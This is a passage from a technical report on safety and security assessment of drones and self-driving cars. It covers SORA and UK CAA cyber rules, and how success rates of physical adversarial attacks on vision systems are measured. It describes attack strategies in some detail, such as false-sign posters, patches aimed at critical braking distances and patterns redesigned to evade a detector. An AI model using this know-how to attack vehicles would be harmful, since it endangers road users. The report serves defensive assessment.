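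EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains version 2.5 of SORA, which starts from target levels of safety for people not involved in the operation. The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The target in the air is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

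The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below. For a drone up to 1 metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second, the class runs from 1 over ground closed to the public to 7 over crowds. It is 5 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Larger and faster drones start higher.

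Operators can then subtract points from the class for measures that protect people on the ground. They can subtract 1 or 2 points if most people are indoors and the drone could not break through a roof. They can also subtract 1 or 2 points for a parachute or another device that softens the impact, depending on how strong the evidence for it is. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. An operation with a final class above 7 is outside SORA.

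Air risk has four classes, from a to d, based on how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft, which depends on altitude, nearby airports and the type of airspace. The final ground risk class and the residual air risk class together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.

A higher SAIL means that the operator may lose control of the drone less often. The following figures are illustrative. If each loss of control kills 0.01 people on average, the ground target allows one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours:

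0.000001 deaths per hour ÷ 0.01 deaths per loss of control = 0.0001 losses of control per hour

Over a denser area, where each loss of control kills 0.1 people on average, the limit becomes one in 100,000 hours. The SAIL also determines who checks the design. Up to SAIL III, authorities may accept a statement from the designer. SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and SAIL V and VI require a full type certificate.

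SORA's definition of "loss of control" helps link a perception error to harm. If a misled detector makes the drone stop and return home under a planned procedure, the operation is still in control. Control is lost if the drone leaves its permitted volume, crashes, or makes an unplanned flight termination. A car that brakes for a false obstacle may stop safely, but a drone that ends its flight early could still cause harm as it comes down.

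EASA excludes security from the scope of SORA, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. As a result, a drone gets credit for a parachute that should work after an ordinary failure, even though an attacker who has taken over the drone's main computer might be able to disable it. An attacker can also choose a place where more people are at risk. SORA partly allows for this by using the highest population density in the operating area and its surrounding buffer, and by requiring measures to keep the drone from flying away.

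### Security requirements tied to the SAIL

JARUS added security through a Cyber Safety Extension to SORA 2.5. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adapted it for British operators in a document numbered CAP 3098. CAA's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) attaches 22 security criteria to five of SORA's safety objectives. The required robustness depends on the SAIL:

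| Safety objective | SAIL I | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent operator | None | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Maintenance | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Safe and reliable design | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Radio link | None | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| External services | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Robustness combines how well a measure works with how good the evidence for it is. At the low level, the operator usually just declares that a measure is in place. The medium level requires documents, and the high level usually requires confirmation by a competent third party.

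For the design objective, an operator at SAIL I or II reviews the planned operation for cyber threats and selects a drone with suitable protections. From SAIL III, the operator has to assess the risks using a method the CAA accepts and evaluate whether the protections work. Radio link encryption becomes compulsory only at SAIL IV.

Suppose the small suburban drone flies where air traffic is light. Its ground class falls from 5 to 4 because most people are indoors, and to 3 with a parachute. Suppose also that the operation would be at SAIL II with the parachute and SAIL III without it. Fitting the parachute then removes the duty to carry out a formal security risk assessment and to test the protections, although it makes the drone no harder to attack. The CAA's approach is consistent, since a softer crash does less harm whatever caused it, but the SAIL is then a poor measure of how well the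 drone would resist an attack.

### Where an estimate of attack likelihood could enter

SORA estimates how often several kinds of events occur, including encounters with other aircraft and losses of control, but it does not estimate how often attacks occur. The SAIL is set before an operator considers the security criteria, and those criteria do not change it.

One design criterion requires that "probable cyber threats" should not make the drone leave its operating area. This comes close to requiring an estimate of likelihood, but the CAA sets no threshold for "probable", so two operators could use different ones.

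Appendix B of CAP 3098 contains a risk assessment template with a field for the "probability of the vulnerability being exploited" and another for the impact. Operators usually multiply the two to get a risk rating, then repeat the calculation after adding protections. The probability field is the only request for something like a likelihood of use in the official documents for either route. The template has no scale or time period, and it does not separate the chance that someone tries an attack from the chance that the attempt works. The CAA recommends threat reports from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and catalogues of known attack techniques. These can help an operator list possible attacks, but the catalogues do not give the number of attempts per flight hour.

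The score therefore depends heavily on who fills in the form. In a hypothetical example where both fields run from 1 to 5, an operator who rates the probability of an attack 2 and its impact 5 gets a score of 10. Another operator with the same drone who rates the probability 4 and the impact 5 gets 20. Nothing in the template would show which operator was right. The template is optional, and operators may instead use other accepted methods, such as the international standard ISO 27005.

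Operators may leave some attacks out of their assessments. The CAA advises them to use a reasonable worst case and to ignore implausible scenarios or "highly complex chains of events". An operator could exclude an adversarial patch on these grounds, because it does harm only if the detector errs, the flight software acts on the error and nothing corrects it in time. The advice keeps assessments manageable, but the number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its probability when the attacker can keep trying.

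Leaving likelihood out has some advantages. Requirements based on consequences stay valid when attackers' intentions change, which can happen faster than changes to an aircraft's design. Brown and Cox's advice to choose defences that work across a range of attack probabilities supports this approach.

The drawback is that the level of protection may not match the threat. For example, a drone inspecting a remote pipeline during a sabotage campaign flies over few people, so its SAIL is likely to be low and its security requirements light, even though someone has a strong motive to attack. SORA also leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, so the presence of the pipeline does not raise the level. A drone filming a suburban street may face stricter requirements, although nobody wants to interfere with it.

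Without an attack rate, an operator also cannot show that the target of one death per million flight hours still holds when people attack the drone. Once the inputs exist, including attacks takes only simple arithmetic, as this example with illustrative figures shows. If a fleet flies 100,000 hours a year, the target allows 0.1 deaths a year. If ordinary failures cause eight losses of control a year, each killing 0.01 people on average, they account for 0.08 of those deaths. Attacks can then cause at most 0.02 deaths a year if the fleet is to meet the target.

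Suppose that an attack on the drones' landing-site detector causes an error in 20% of attempts, and that one error in ten leads to a loss of control. Each attempt then causes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 losses of control. The number of attempts the fleet can face each year without missing the target is:

- if attackers strike at random: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 × 0.01) = 100
- if attackers choose crowded places, where each loss of control kills 0.1 people: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 10

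An assessor who cannot estimate the number of attempts may still be able to judge whether ten a year is plausible. The calculation also shows how much the result depends on where the attacker chooses to strike, which SORA's model of ordinary failures does not need to include.

A Bayesian network could extend this calculation by linking events such as an attempted attack, a detector error, a loss of control and a death, with each event's probability depending on the events leading to it. Assessors could update the probabilities of the intermediate events with test results and let the detector's error rate vary with light or weather. They would still need a separate estimate of the probability of an attempt, because modelling the later events in more detail does not provide one.

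### Whether the rules cover learned perception

The aircraft rules protect against electronic interactions, so it is unclear whether their wording covers a pattern painted beside a runway. The paint is not electronic, and the camera that photographs it is working correctly. The scope statement of DO-356, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, also excludes the safety aspects of "physical attacks", which it assigns to aviation security under the international rules in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention.

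The opposite reading can also be defended. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014), the original edition of DO-356, includes the consequences of "malware and forged data" in airworthiness security. A pattern designed to make the detector report a false runway has much the same effect as forged data, and the error arises inside an electronic system. Aviation security deals mainly with threats such as hijacking and sabotage. An airport guard looking for intruders and explosives has little reason to recognise a pattern that only a neural network misreads.

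The narrow reading fits the standards' wording better. "Physical attack" in the aviation standards may not mean the same as an adversarial attack made through the vehicle's surroundings, but an interaction made entirely with paint is hard to call electronic. Projected light is less clear, because the attacker uses an electronic device to send a signal into a sensor. If an authority adopts the narrow reading, a manufacturer could leave printed patterns out of its security assessment. Its ordinary safety assessment might cover misleading ground markings, but probably as chance events, not as the work of an attacker who chooses the worst marking and moment.

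The same question could arise for drones in the United States. According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would require drone manufacturers to protect equipment, systems and networks from IUEI. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026).

British drone guidance mentions machine learning directly, and its scope is not limited to threats described as "electronic". The CAA warns that manipulated, incomplete, wrongly labelled or biased training data can compromise a drone's autonomous control, which covers data poisoning. The guidance on sensors mentions cameras used to detect and avoid other aircraft, but the attacks it describes are jamming and false radio signals. The British guidance does not specifically discuss images designed to mislead a trained model,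 although its general instruction to assess machine learning thoroughly could cover them.

To protect drones, the CAA suggests auditing where training data comes from and using the same unchangeable software on every drone. Fixed software is harder to tamper with, but identical software gives every drone the same detector, so a pattern that misleads one is likely to mislead the others until the manufacturer issues an update. In 2025, the CAA considered it premature to suggest more specific measures.

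Rules written for AI may close some of these gaps. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) says that EASA opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this framework into the rules for each field of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

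iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That definition includes both a pattern painted on a runway and a forged radio signal. If aviation rules adopted it, manufacturers would have to consider painted patterns, but they would still need a way to rate how difficult the attack is and how often it works.

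## Measuring attack success against the learned component

The official methods leave out the attack success rate, which researchers measure in experiments on learned components. Published rates for broadly similar attacks range from 0% to 100%. Part of this spread reflects real differences between components, since a patch that defeats one detector may do nothing to another, and the rest comes from differences in what the experimenters counted.

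### Successes out of what?

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For example, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of video frames in which the attack worked by the total number of frames. Other researchers count whole drives or individual objects, or leave out objects that the detector missed even without the attack.

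In a hypothetical test, researchers put the same patch on five stop signs and drive past each sign twice. The detector processes 50 frames per drive, 500 in all, and misses the sign in 350 of them. In 100 of those 350 frames, it would have missed an unpatched sign too, because the sign was still far away. On two of the ten drives, each past a different sign, the car never registers the sign.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Attack success rate |
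|---|---|---|
| All frames | 350 ÷ 500 | 70% |
| Frames in which the detector finds a clean sign | 250 ÷ 400 | 62.5% |
| Signs hidden on at least one drive | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Drives | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

All four rates are correct, but an assessor who wants to multiply the rate by a number of attempts needs the last one, because each drive past the sign is one attempt. Using the frame rate instead would overstate the expected number of hidden signs by a factor of three and a half.

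*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tests patches meant to hide cars from an overhead camera. Its main digital measure is the average fall in the detector's confidence, taken only over cars the detector had found before the attack. Leaving out objects the detector already missed is reasonable, because an attack cannot hide them, but the result then depends on how good the detector was to begin with, since a weak detector leaves only the cars that are easiest to detect in the count.

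Their tests also show why an experiment needs a control. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2% on mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. A patch designed to mislead the detector, placed on the car's roof, cut the score to 6.0%. A random pattern of the same size in the same place cut it to 20.0%, so roughly 36 of the 50 points lost did not depend on the patch's design. A paper without this control would attribute the whole drop to the design.

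The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Woo and Lee designed some patches using simulated weather and others without it. The roof patch designed without weather caused a greater loss of confidence (73% against 54%), and they conclude that simulated weather does not help. But the patch designed with weather was slightly stronger when measured by mAP, both on the roof and in the other two placements they tried.

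### A sign missed in 70% of frames and still read in time

A rate per frame also doesn't show the order of the errors. In another invented example, a car approaches a patched stop sign at 10 metres per second. Starting 50 metres away, its detector processes ten frames a second, or one per metre. The patch fools the detector in 35 of the 50 frames, or 70%. It fails in the first ten frames, where it is too small in the image to have any effect, and in five scattered later frames.

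Suppose the car accepts a sign after reading it correctly in three frames in a row. It then accepts this one 48 metres away. At 10 metres per second, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared stops the car in 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres, leaving 23 metres to spare. The attack therefore fails on this drive even though it succeeded in 70% of frames.

If the 15 correct frames had come at the end instead, the rate per frame would still be 70%, but the car would not have accepted the sign until it was 13 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes almost twice the braking force, even if the car reacts instantly.

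### Why digital results shrink in the physical world

In most experiments, researchers begin by pasting the patch into stored images. According to *AdvScene* (2026), a printed patch must also work despite the effects of printing, camera capture, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light.

Adversarial patches become less effective with distance because they fill fewer pixels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision on photographs of a printed patch rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in digital tests on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The strongest attack changed the estimated distance to the car ahead by 34 metres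 on average when that car was within 20 metres, and by about 8 metres when it was further away. This seriously limits attacks that try to hide a sign, because the car first sees the sign from far away.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) varied conditions, including angle and light, one at a time in a fixed indoor scene. A small printed patch squarely facing the camera cut the detector's confidence in identifying a tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting the patch 30 degrees in one direction brought the confidence back up to 0.77. A second type of patch stopped working when very bright light overexposed the image, but its digital copy worked at every brightness they simulated.

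The researchers then tried to close the gap by training a small network to reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp digitally. With the patch in view, the detector scored an mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the best digital imitation, so a digital test would have greatly overstated the damage the patch caused. The experiment shows that changes in lighting are hard to simulate accurately, but the size of the gap may not carry over to roads, because the scene held seven household objects and the patches came from an ordinary office printer.

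Cameras add their own distortions. Woo and Lee cite earlier work in which differences between cameras' image processing strongly affected how stable an attack was. When Schack and colleagues blurred their images heavily enough, the patch no longer affected what the detector found.

The best attack in digital tests may not be the best one outdoors. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, against 73% for a patch on the roof. For physical tests, they give results credited to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. On a side street filmed from 40 metres up, the detector kept 20–34% of its normal confidence with the roof patch, and 43% or 75% with the strips. This is probably because the roof patch moves with the car, while the strips work only if they line up with it. Even the roof patch was unreliable. In a car park filmed from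 a drone, the detector kept between 21% and 75% of its confidence, depending on the car and the light.

Attack success falls most when the target model changes. Ma and colleagues retested SIB, an older sign attack developed on one detector. In digital tests, it succeeded in 98.6% of cases against that detector and in 0.5–20.4% against seven others. Their own attack transferred much better, but still unevenly. On a sunny day, with the camera 25–30 metres away, it worked in every frame against one detector and in 17% of frames against another.

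Some attacks remain effective outside digital tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a patch kept a high success rate when it was printed and used in real scenes. A digital score can also be too low, as Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) found in *FlyTrap*, which tested drones that follow a person. Their attack uses a patterned umbrella to make the person look further away, so that the drone flies closer. The digital score averaged 54% across four tracking models. In physical tests with the strongest version of the pattern, printed for two of those models, the drone ended up within half a metre of the umbrella every time. The pattern fills more of the image as the drone approaches, so each error makes the next one larger, and a test on stored video cannot reproduce that.

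The success rates from those physical tests also include trials that had already met one of the attacker's goals when they began. Xie and colleagues ran seven trials per model, starting 6 to 12 metres away, with a person carrying the drone by hand. One goal was to bring the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, and all the patterns scored 100%. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven trials began within that range. The half-metre goal is more informative because no trial started that close, and the simpler patterns scored 0% on it.

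### Testing the attacks on cars people can buy

Commercial systems are a harder test because the attacker does not know the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Later papers also tested commercial cars, but each used only one model of car, so it was unclear whether that car was typical.

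A study presented at the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in 2025 was the first large-scale test of academic attacks on the sign recognition systems in commercial vehicles. The researchers tested four vehicle models, whose systems accounted for at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023. They published a list of five models, one of them a decoy, so the exact four are not public. They developed three well-known attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on two freely available detectors, and targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They ran all tests outdoors on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar.

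Some attacks succeeded in 100% of trials against one system's recognition of one kind of sign, but this success did not carry over to other signs or to most other systems. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the same methods do on academic models. FTE, a black-box attack on sign recognition introduced in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), failed on all four cars.

An average is a poor summary of results like these. Suppose an attack always works on one of eight combinations of car and sign and never on the other seven. Its average success rate is 12.5%, which matches none of the eight. A manufacturer needs the result for its own car, which is either 0% or 100%. A road authority could use an average, but would have to weight it by how many of each car are on the road.

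### Spatial memorization

The NDSS researchers also found a reason why results on a detector may not predict results on a car. Once many commercial systems have read a sign, they remember it until the car no longer needs to react to it, for example because the car has passed the sign. The researchers call this spatial memorization. It resembles the tracking described earlier, which bridges gaps between frames, but the memory is tied to a place on the road and does not fade after a few missed frames.

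Of the two main kinds of sign attack, memory makes hiding a sign harder and creating a false one easier. The car remembers a sign after one correct reading, so an attacker hiding a sign has to prevent every reading until it is too late for the car to respond. An attacker creating a false sign needs the car to misread the object only once.

The researchers built this into new success metrics for whole systems. A simplified version, which is not their own formula, shows the effect. Suppose the car gets *n* separate looks at the sign, the attack fools each look with probability *f*, and the looks are independent. Then:

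- probability of hiding a real sign = *fⁿ*
- probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

With five looks, the results are:

| Success per look | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 95.1% | more than 99.9% |

When each kind of attack succeeds on 50% of looks, their overall success rates differ by 93.8 percentage points. The NDSS study reports that the gap can be at least that large, and that the older metrics can misstate system-level success by about 50 points. In the table, an attacker would have to succeed on about 98% of looks to hide a sign on nine drives out of ten.

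Real looks are not independent, because a patch that fails in one frame will often fail in the next. If all five looks always succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would equal *f*. The study therefore describes hiding as harder than creation "if not equally hard". Misclassification should be at least as hard as hiding, because the attacker has to suppress the true reading as well as produce the false one.

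Memory changes which attacks deserve an assessor's attention. It protects against attacks that hide a stop sign, which may be the more alarming scenario, but it makes false signs easier to create and turns a brief error into a lasting one. These effects apply only to cars with such a memory, so the assessor has to find out whether the system has one.

### A later attack on two commercial cars

Ma and colleagues took the easier route and created false signs. Their attack is a printed poster that resembles street art or advertising but registers as a traffic sign. Outdoors, with a camera like those in a self-driving system, it succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. That average conceals a wide range:

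| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

They argue that even the 47.8% at night can amount to 100% for a system with spatial memorization, because one reading is enough. They did not test that claim on a commercial car at night.

They tested commercial cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon, driving each car past the poster ten times per scenario while someone in the back seat checked whether the false sign appeared on the display. Between drives they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, because a sign left over from the previous drive would have counted as a success. The attack worked on 97% of drives.

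This is compatible with the low rates in the NDSS study. Ma and colleagues used a newer method that transfers better between models, and they tested only the creation of signs, while the NDSS tests also covered hiding. They tested two cars instead of four. One of the two does not recognise stop signs, so they concentrated on the speed limit and added a children-crossing sign on the other car. The result shows that some current cars are vulnerable to false signs, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could hide a stop sign from them.

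### What to ask of a reported rate

The first thing to check is how many independent trials the rate rests on. In the invented test above, the detector missed the sign in 350 of 500 frames, but the frames came from only ten drives, and frames from the same drive share the same sign, weather and light. Treating the frames as separate trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66–74%, which overstates the precision. The 95% interval for 2 successes in 10 drives is about 3–56%.

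Perfect scores need the same caution:

| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 7 successes in 7 trials | 59–100% |
| 10 in 10 | 69–100% |
| 29 in 30 | 83–99.9% |
| 0 in 10 | 0–31% |

The drone tests included seven trials of each tracking model. The 97% success rate for commercial cars would fit 29 successes in 30 drives, but Ma and colleagues give only the number of drives per scenario. The last row matters to manufacturers because ten failures in a row are still compatible with an attack that works almost a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of drives, a manufacturer would need 59 drives without a success.

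An assessor should next look for results broken down by distance, angle, light and target model, and use those closest to the vehicle's actual operation. Since attackers can wait for good conditions, the false stop sign's 85.4% success rate in sunny weather is a better guide than its overall rate of 83.3%. Both figures may not apply to a car with a different detector.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that papers often present isolated successes, which do not reveal a patch's limits, and that success rates based on video frames do not allow a fair comparison between patches. Reporting only the best results can also inflate the success rate. Suppose researchers make 20 patches that each work on half of all drives, and test each one ten times. The chance that at least one patch succeeds in 8 or more of its ten tests is about two in three.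 If they publish only that patch, readers will see a rate of 80% or more for an attack whose true rate is 50%. Common test protocols would make such selection easier to spot, but *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) still describes shared datasets, metrics and protocols for vehicle vision as a direction for future research.

Finally, an assessor should check whether the attack was tested against any defences, and whether those defences made the system less accurate. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a defence called NAPGuard effectively eliminated the printed patch, but the poster of Ma and colleagues still succeeded 83% of the time against it. Another defence, NutNet, cut the poster's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, which no manufacturer could accept. Chen and colleagues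 tested a defence that randomly alters the image against an attack on distance estimates. It reduced the error for a nearby car from 18 metres to 5, but for cars 60–80 metres away it turned an error of 5 metres into one of 22 metres in the opposite direction.

A test against defences is also more informative if the attacker knew about them. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when a tracked object moves or changes size in an unusual way. PercepGuard caught the original pattern 61% of the time. After they redesigned the pattern with such defences in mind, PercepGuard caught it only 2.8% of the time, and the attack's digital score against one tracking model fell only from 79% to 77%.

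## From a wrong detection to a crash: effects on the whole vehicle

A detector's error causes a crash only if it lasts through the time the vehicle has to respond. Tracking, sensor fusion and timely braking can prevent errors from causing harm, but a control system can also make an error larger, as flight tests on camera drones have shown. An attack with a low success rate against the detector can therefore cause a collision, even though one with a high rate may have no effect on the vehicle.

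### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

A tracker registers an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that Autoware, an open-source driving system, registers an object after 3 detections and drops it after 5 misses. Another tracker they tested waits for 40 misses before dropping an object.

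To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the tracker from registering it or cause enough misses in a row for the tracker to drop it. The following illustrative figures show how likely such a run is, if each frame is independent of the others:

| Attack success rate per frame | Next 5 frames all missed | Next 40 frames all missed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 1.5% |
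| 98% | 90% | 45% |

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack on detection alone can succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking. The last row helps to explain this estimate.

Misses tend to come in groups, which helps the attacker. Suppose each of 20 frames has a 50% chance of a miss. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least five misses in a row is about 25%. If the ten expected misses come in one block, a tracker with Autoware's settings is certain to drop the sign. An assessor therefore needs to know the longest run of errors as well as their average rate.

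### A stopping-distance example

The tracker has to register the sign while the car can still stop. Ignoring any delay in the software, a car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Wang and colleagues used two braking rates, a gentle 3.4 metres per second squared and a hard 6.0. The formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
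|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 18.4 m | 10.4 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 26.5 m | 15.0 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 36.0 m | 20.4 m |

Suppose the car normally registers a stop sign 45 metres away. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the attacker has to hide the sign only while the car goes from 45 to 36 metres away, which takes 0.6 seconds, or about 12 frames at 20 frames per second. At 25 mph with hard braking, the attacker has to hide it from 45 to 10.4 metres, which takes 3.1 seconds, or 62 frames.

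The same patch could therefore work against the faster car but not the slower one. Delay in the car's software also helps the attacker. If the 35 mph car takes half a second to start braking, it needs almost 44 metres to stop, and the attacker needs to hide the sign for only less than a tenth of a second.

### What tests of the full driving system found

Early research rarely checked whether a detector's error changed how the car drove. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars and found that 74.6% of the works tested only individual components. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% tested the whole system.

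They then simulated three published attacks that hide a stop sign, using 45 combinations of weather, light and speed (10 to 30 mph). Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third did so only at 10 mph, although it fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres of the sign. The tracker had usually registered the sign from further away and still held it in memory.

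In a later, more detailed test, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with attack patterns, filmed them from a real road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the signs. They then applied those detection rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls for speed and steering. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The component-level success rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% across five pairings of attack and detector, but none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at any speed.

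The 71.2% success rate overstates the attack's strength. It is an average over nine distance bands, and the attack scored almost 100% in the five bands beyond 20 metres, where the detector did not find an unaltered sign either. Between 5 and 20 metres, where hiding the sign could have affected the car, the success rate was 33.1%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks for the whole system. They concentrated on the stretch between the furthest point at which the detector could find the sign and the last point at which the car could still stop. Averaged over the three, the results changed as follows:

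| Measure | Original attacks | Redesigned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Component-level success, all distances | 55% | 74% |
| Component-level success, critical distances | 31% | 69% |
| Runs in which the car crossed the stop line | 0% | about 70% |

A moderate improvement against the detector thus greatly changed the outcome for the car. The gain of about 70 percentage points is an average of widely varying results. Against one detector, the redesigned attack caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

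Higher speed helped the attacker here, whereas in the simulations by Shen and colleagues only the slowest car failed to stop. Braking distances explain the difference. The attack they tested worked best within 10 metres. A car at 10 mph can stop in under 2 metres if it brakes hard, so it spends almost two seconds within that range before it has to brake. A car at 30 mph has to start braking 15 metres away, before it enters that range. The redesigned attacks worked better at the longer distances where a faster car has to start braking.

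The finding of no violations also depended on the car's settings. With Autoware's tracker settings and a speed of 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in half of the runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard. A manufacturer can rely on the finding only if its own car brakes as late and as hard as the simulated one.

Attacks that hide people did not show the same weakness either. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, using an attack whose designers had not adapted it to the whole system. The car hit the pedestrian in 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph, averaged over three detectors. The detection rates for this test came from patterns added digitally to real video, so a printed shirt might work less well.

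Zhang reached a similar conclusion with different detectors in a doctoral thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022). Zhang tested two models that estimate objects' positions in three dimensions and found that an attack's effect on their precision was "decoupled" from its effect on driving safety, so the detector that loses the most precision does not necessarily make the car least safe.

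### How errors reach the wheels

More studies of the whole vehicle have since appeared. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 papers, selected from 9,748 search results, that trace an attack through to a failure of the vehicle. It excludes papers that reported no such failure, so it shows how attacks can cause vehicle failures but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

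The papers describe several routes from a model's error to the vehicle's behaviour:

| Error | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Missed object | Collision, or unwanted acceleration |
| False object | Sudden braking, or a standstill |
| Wrong steering angle | Leaving the lane or road, sometimes hitting a wall |
| Wrong traffic-light colour | Ignoring the signal |
| Slower processing | Late reaction and collision |

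The last route to a crash is to slow down detection and tracking, which works even if the detector misses nothing. In one of the 21 papers, an attack called SlowTrack does this by adding many false boxes to the detector's output. It led to crashes in 95% of attempts. A tracker that protects against a few missed frames offers little protection against this delay.

Seven of the 21 papers attacked end-to-end models, which have no separate tracker to filter out a wrong output. In one study, a printed patch at the roadside made the vehicle steer towards it and collide. Other attacks used patterns on billboards to send the car off the road.

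The duration of the error matters for steering too. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off course moves sideways by about half a metre each second. If it has to drift 0.9 metres to leave its lane, the error must last about 1.7 seconds. A wrong output in one frame would hardly move the car, but a billboard in view for several seconds could cause it to leave its lane.

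The search behind the taxonomy ended in January 2024. Its findings on end-to-end driving come largely from networks that predict a steering angle. They may not apply to newer vision-language models that also interpret and produce text.

### Sensor fusion as protection

Fusion can protect a vehicle when an attack affects only one of its sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this assumes an attacker does not, or cannot, mislead all the sensors at once. As long as one sensor is still correct, a fusion algorithm could in principle rely on it.

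How much protection fusion gives depends on what it does when sensors disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera in 90% of attempts, and the lidar independently makes the same error by chance in 1%. Two simple rules give these illustrative success rates for the attacker:

| Fusion rule | Hiding a real obstacle | Creating a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an obstacle if either sensor reports it | 0.9% | 90.1% |
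| Accept an obstacle only if both sensors report it | 90.1% | 0.9% |

The first rule protects well against attacks that hide obstacles but accepts false ones, and the second does the opposite. Real fusion algorithms are more elaborate, but an assessor still needs to test them separately against each kind of attack.

Fusion also helps less with signs than with obstacles. Lidar measures shape and captures little colour or pattern, so it can confirm that there is a flat plate on a post but is a poor check on what is printed on it. For the patched stop sign, a map gives better independent evidence.

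Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that an attack won't mislead a car's camera and lidar at the same time. They changed the shape of a traffic cone so that neither sensor would detect it, while people would see only a slightly damaged cone. In simulation, a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving system, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

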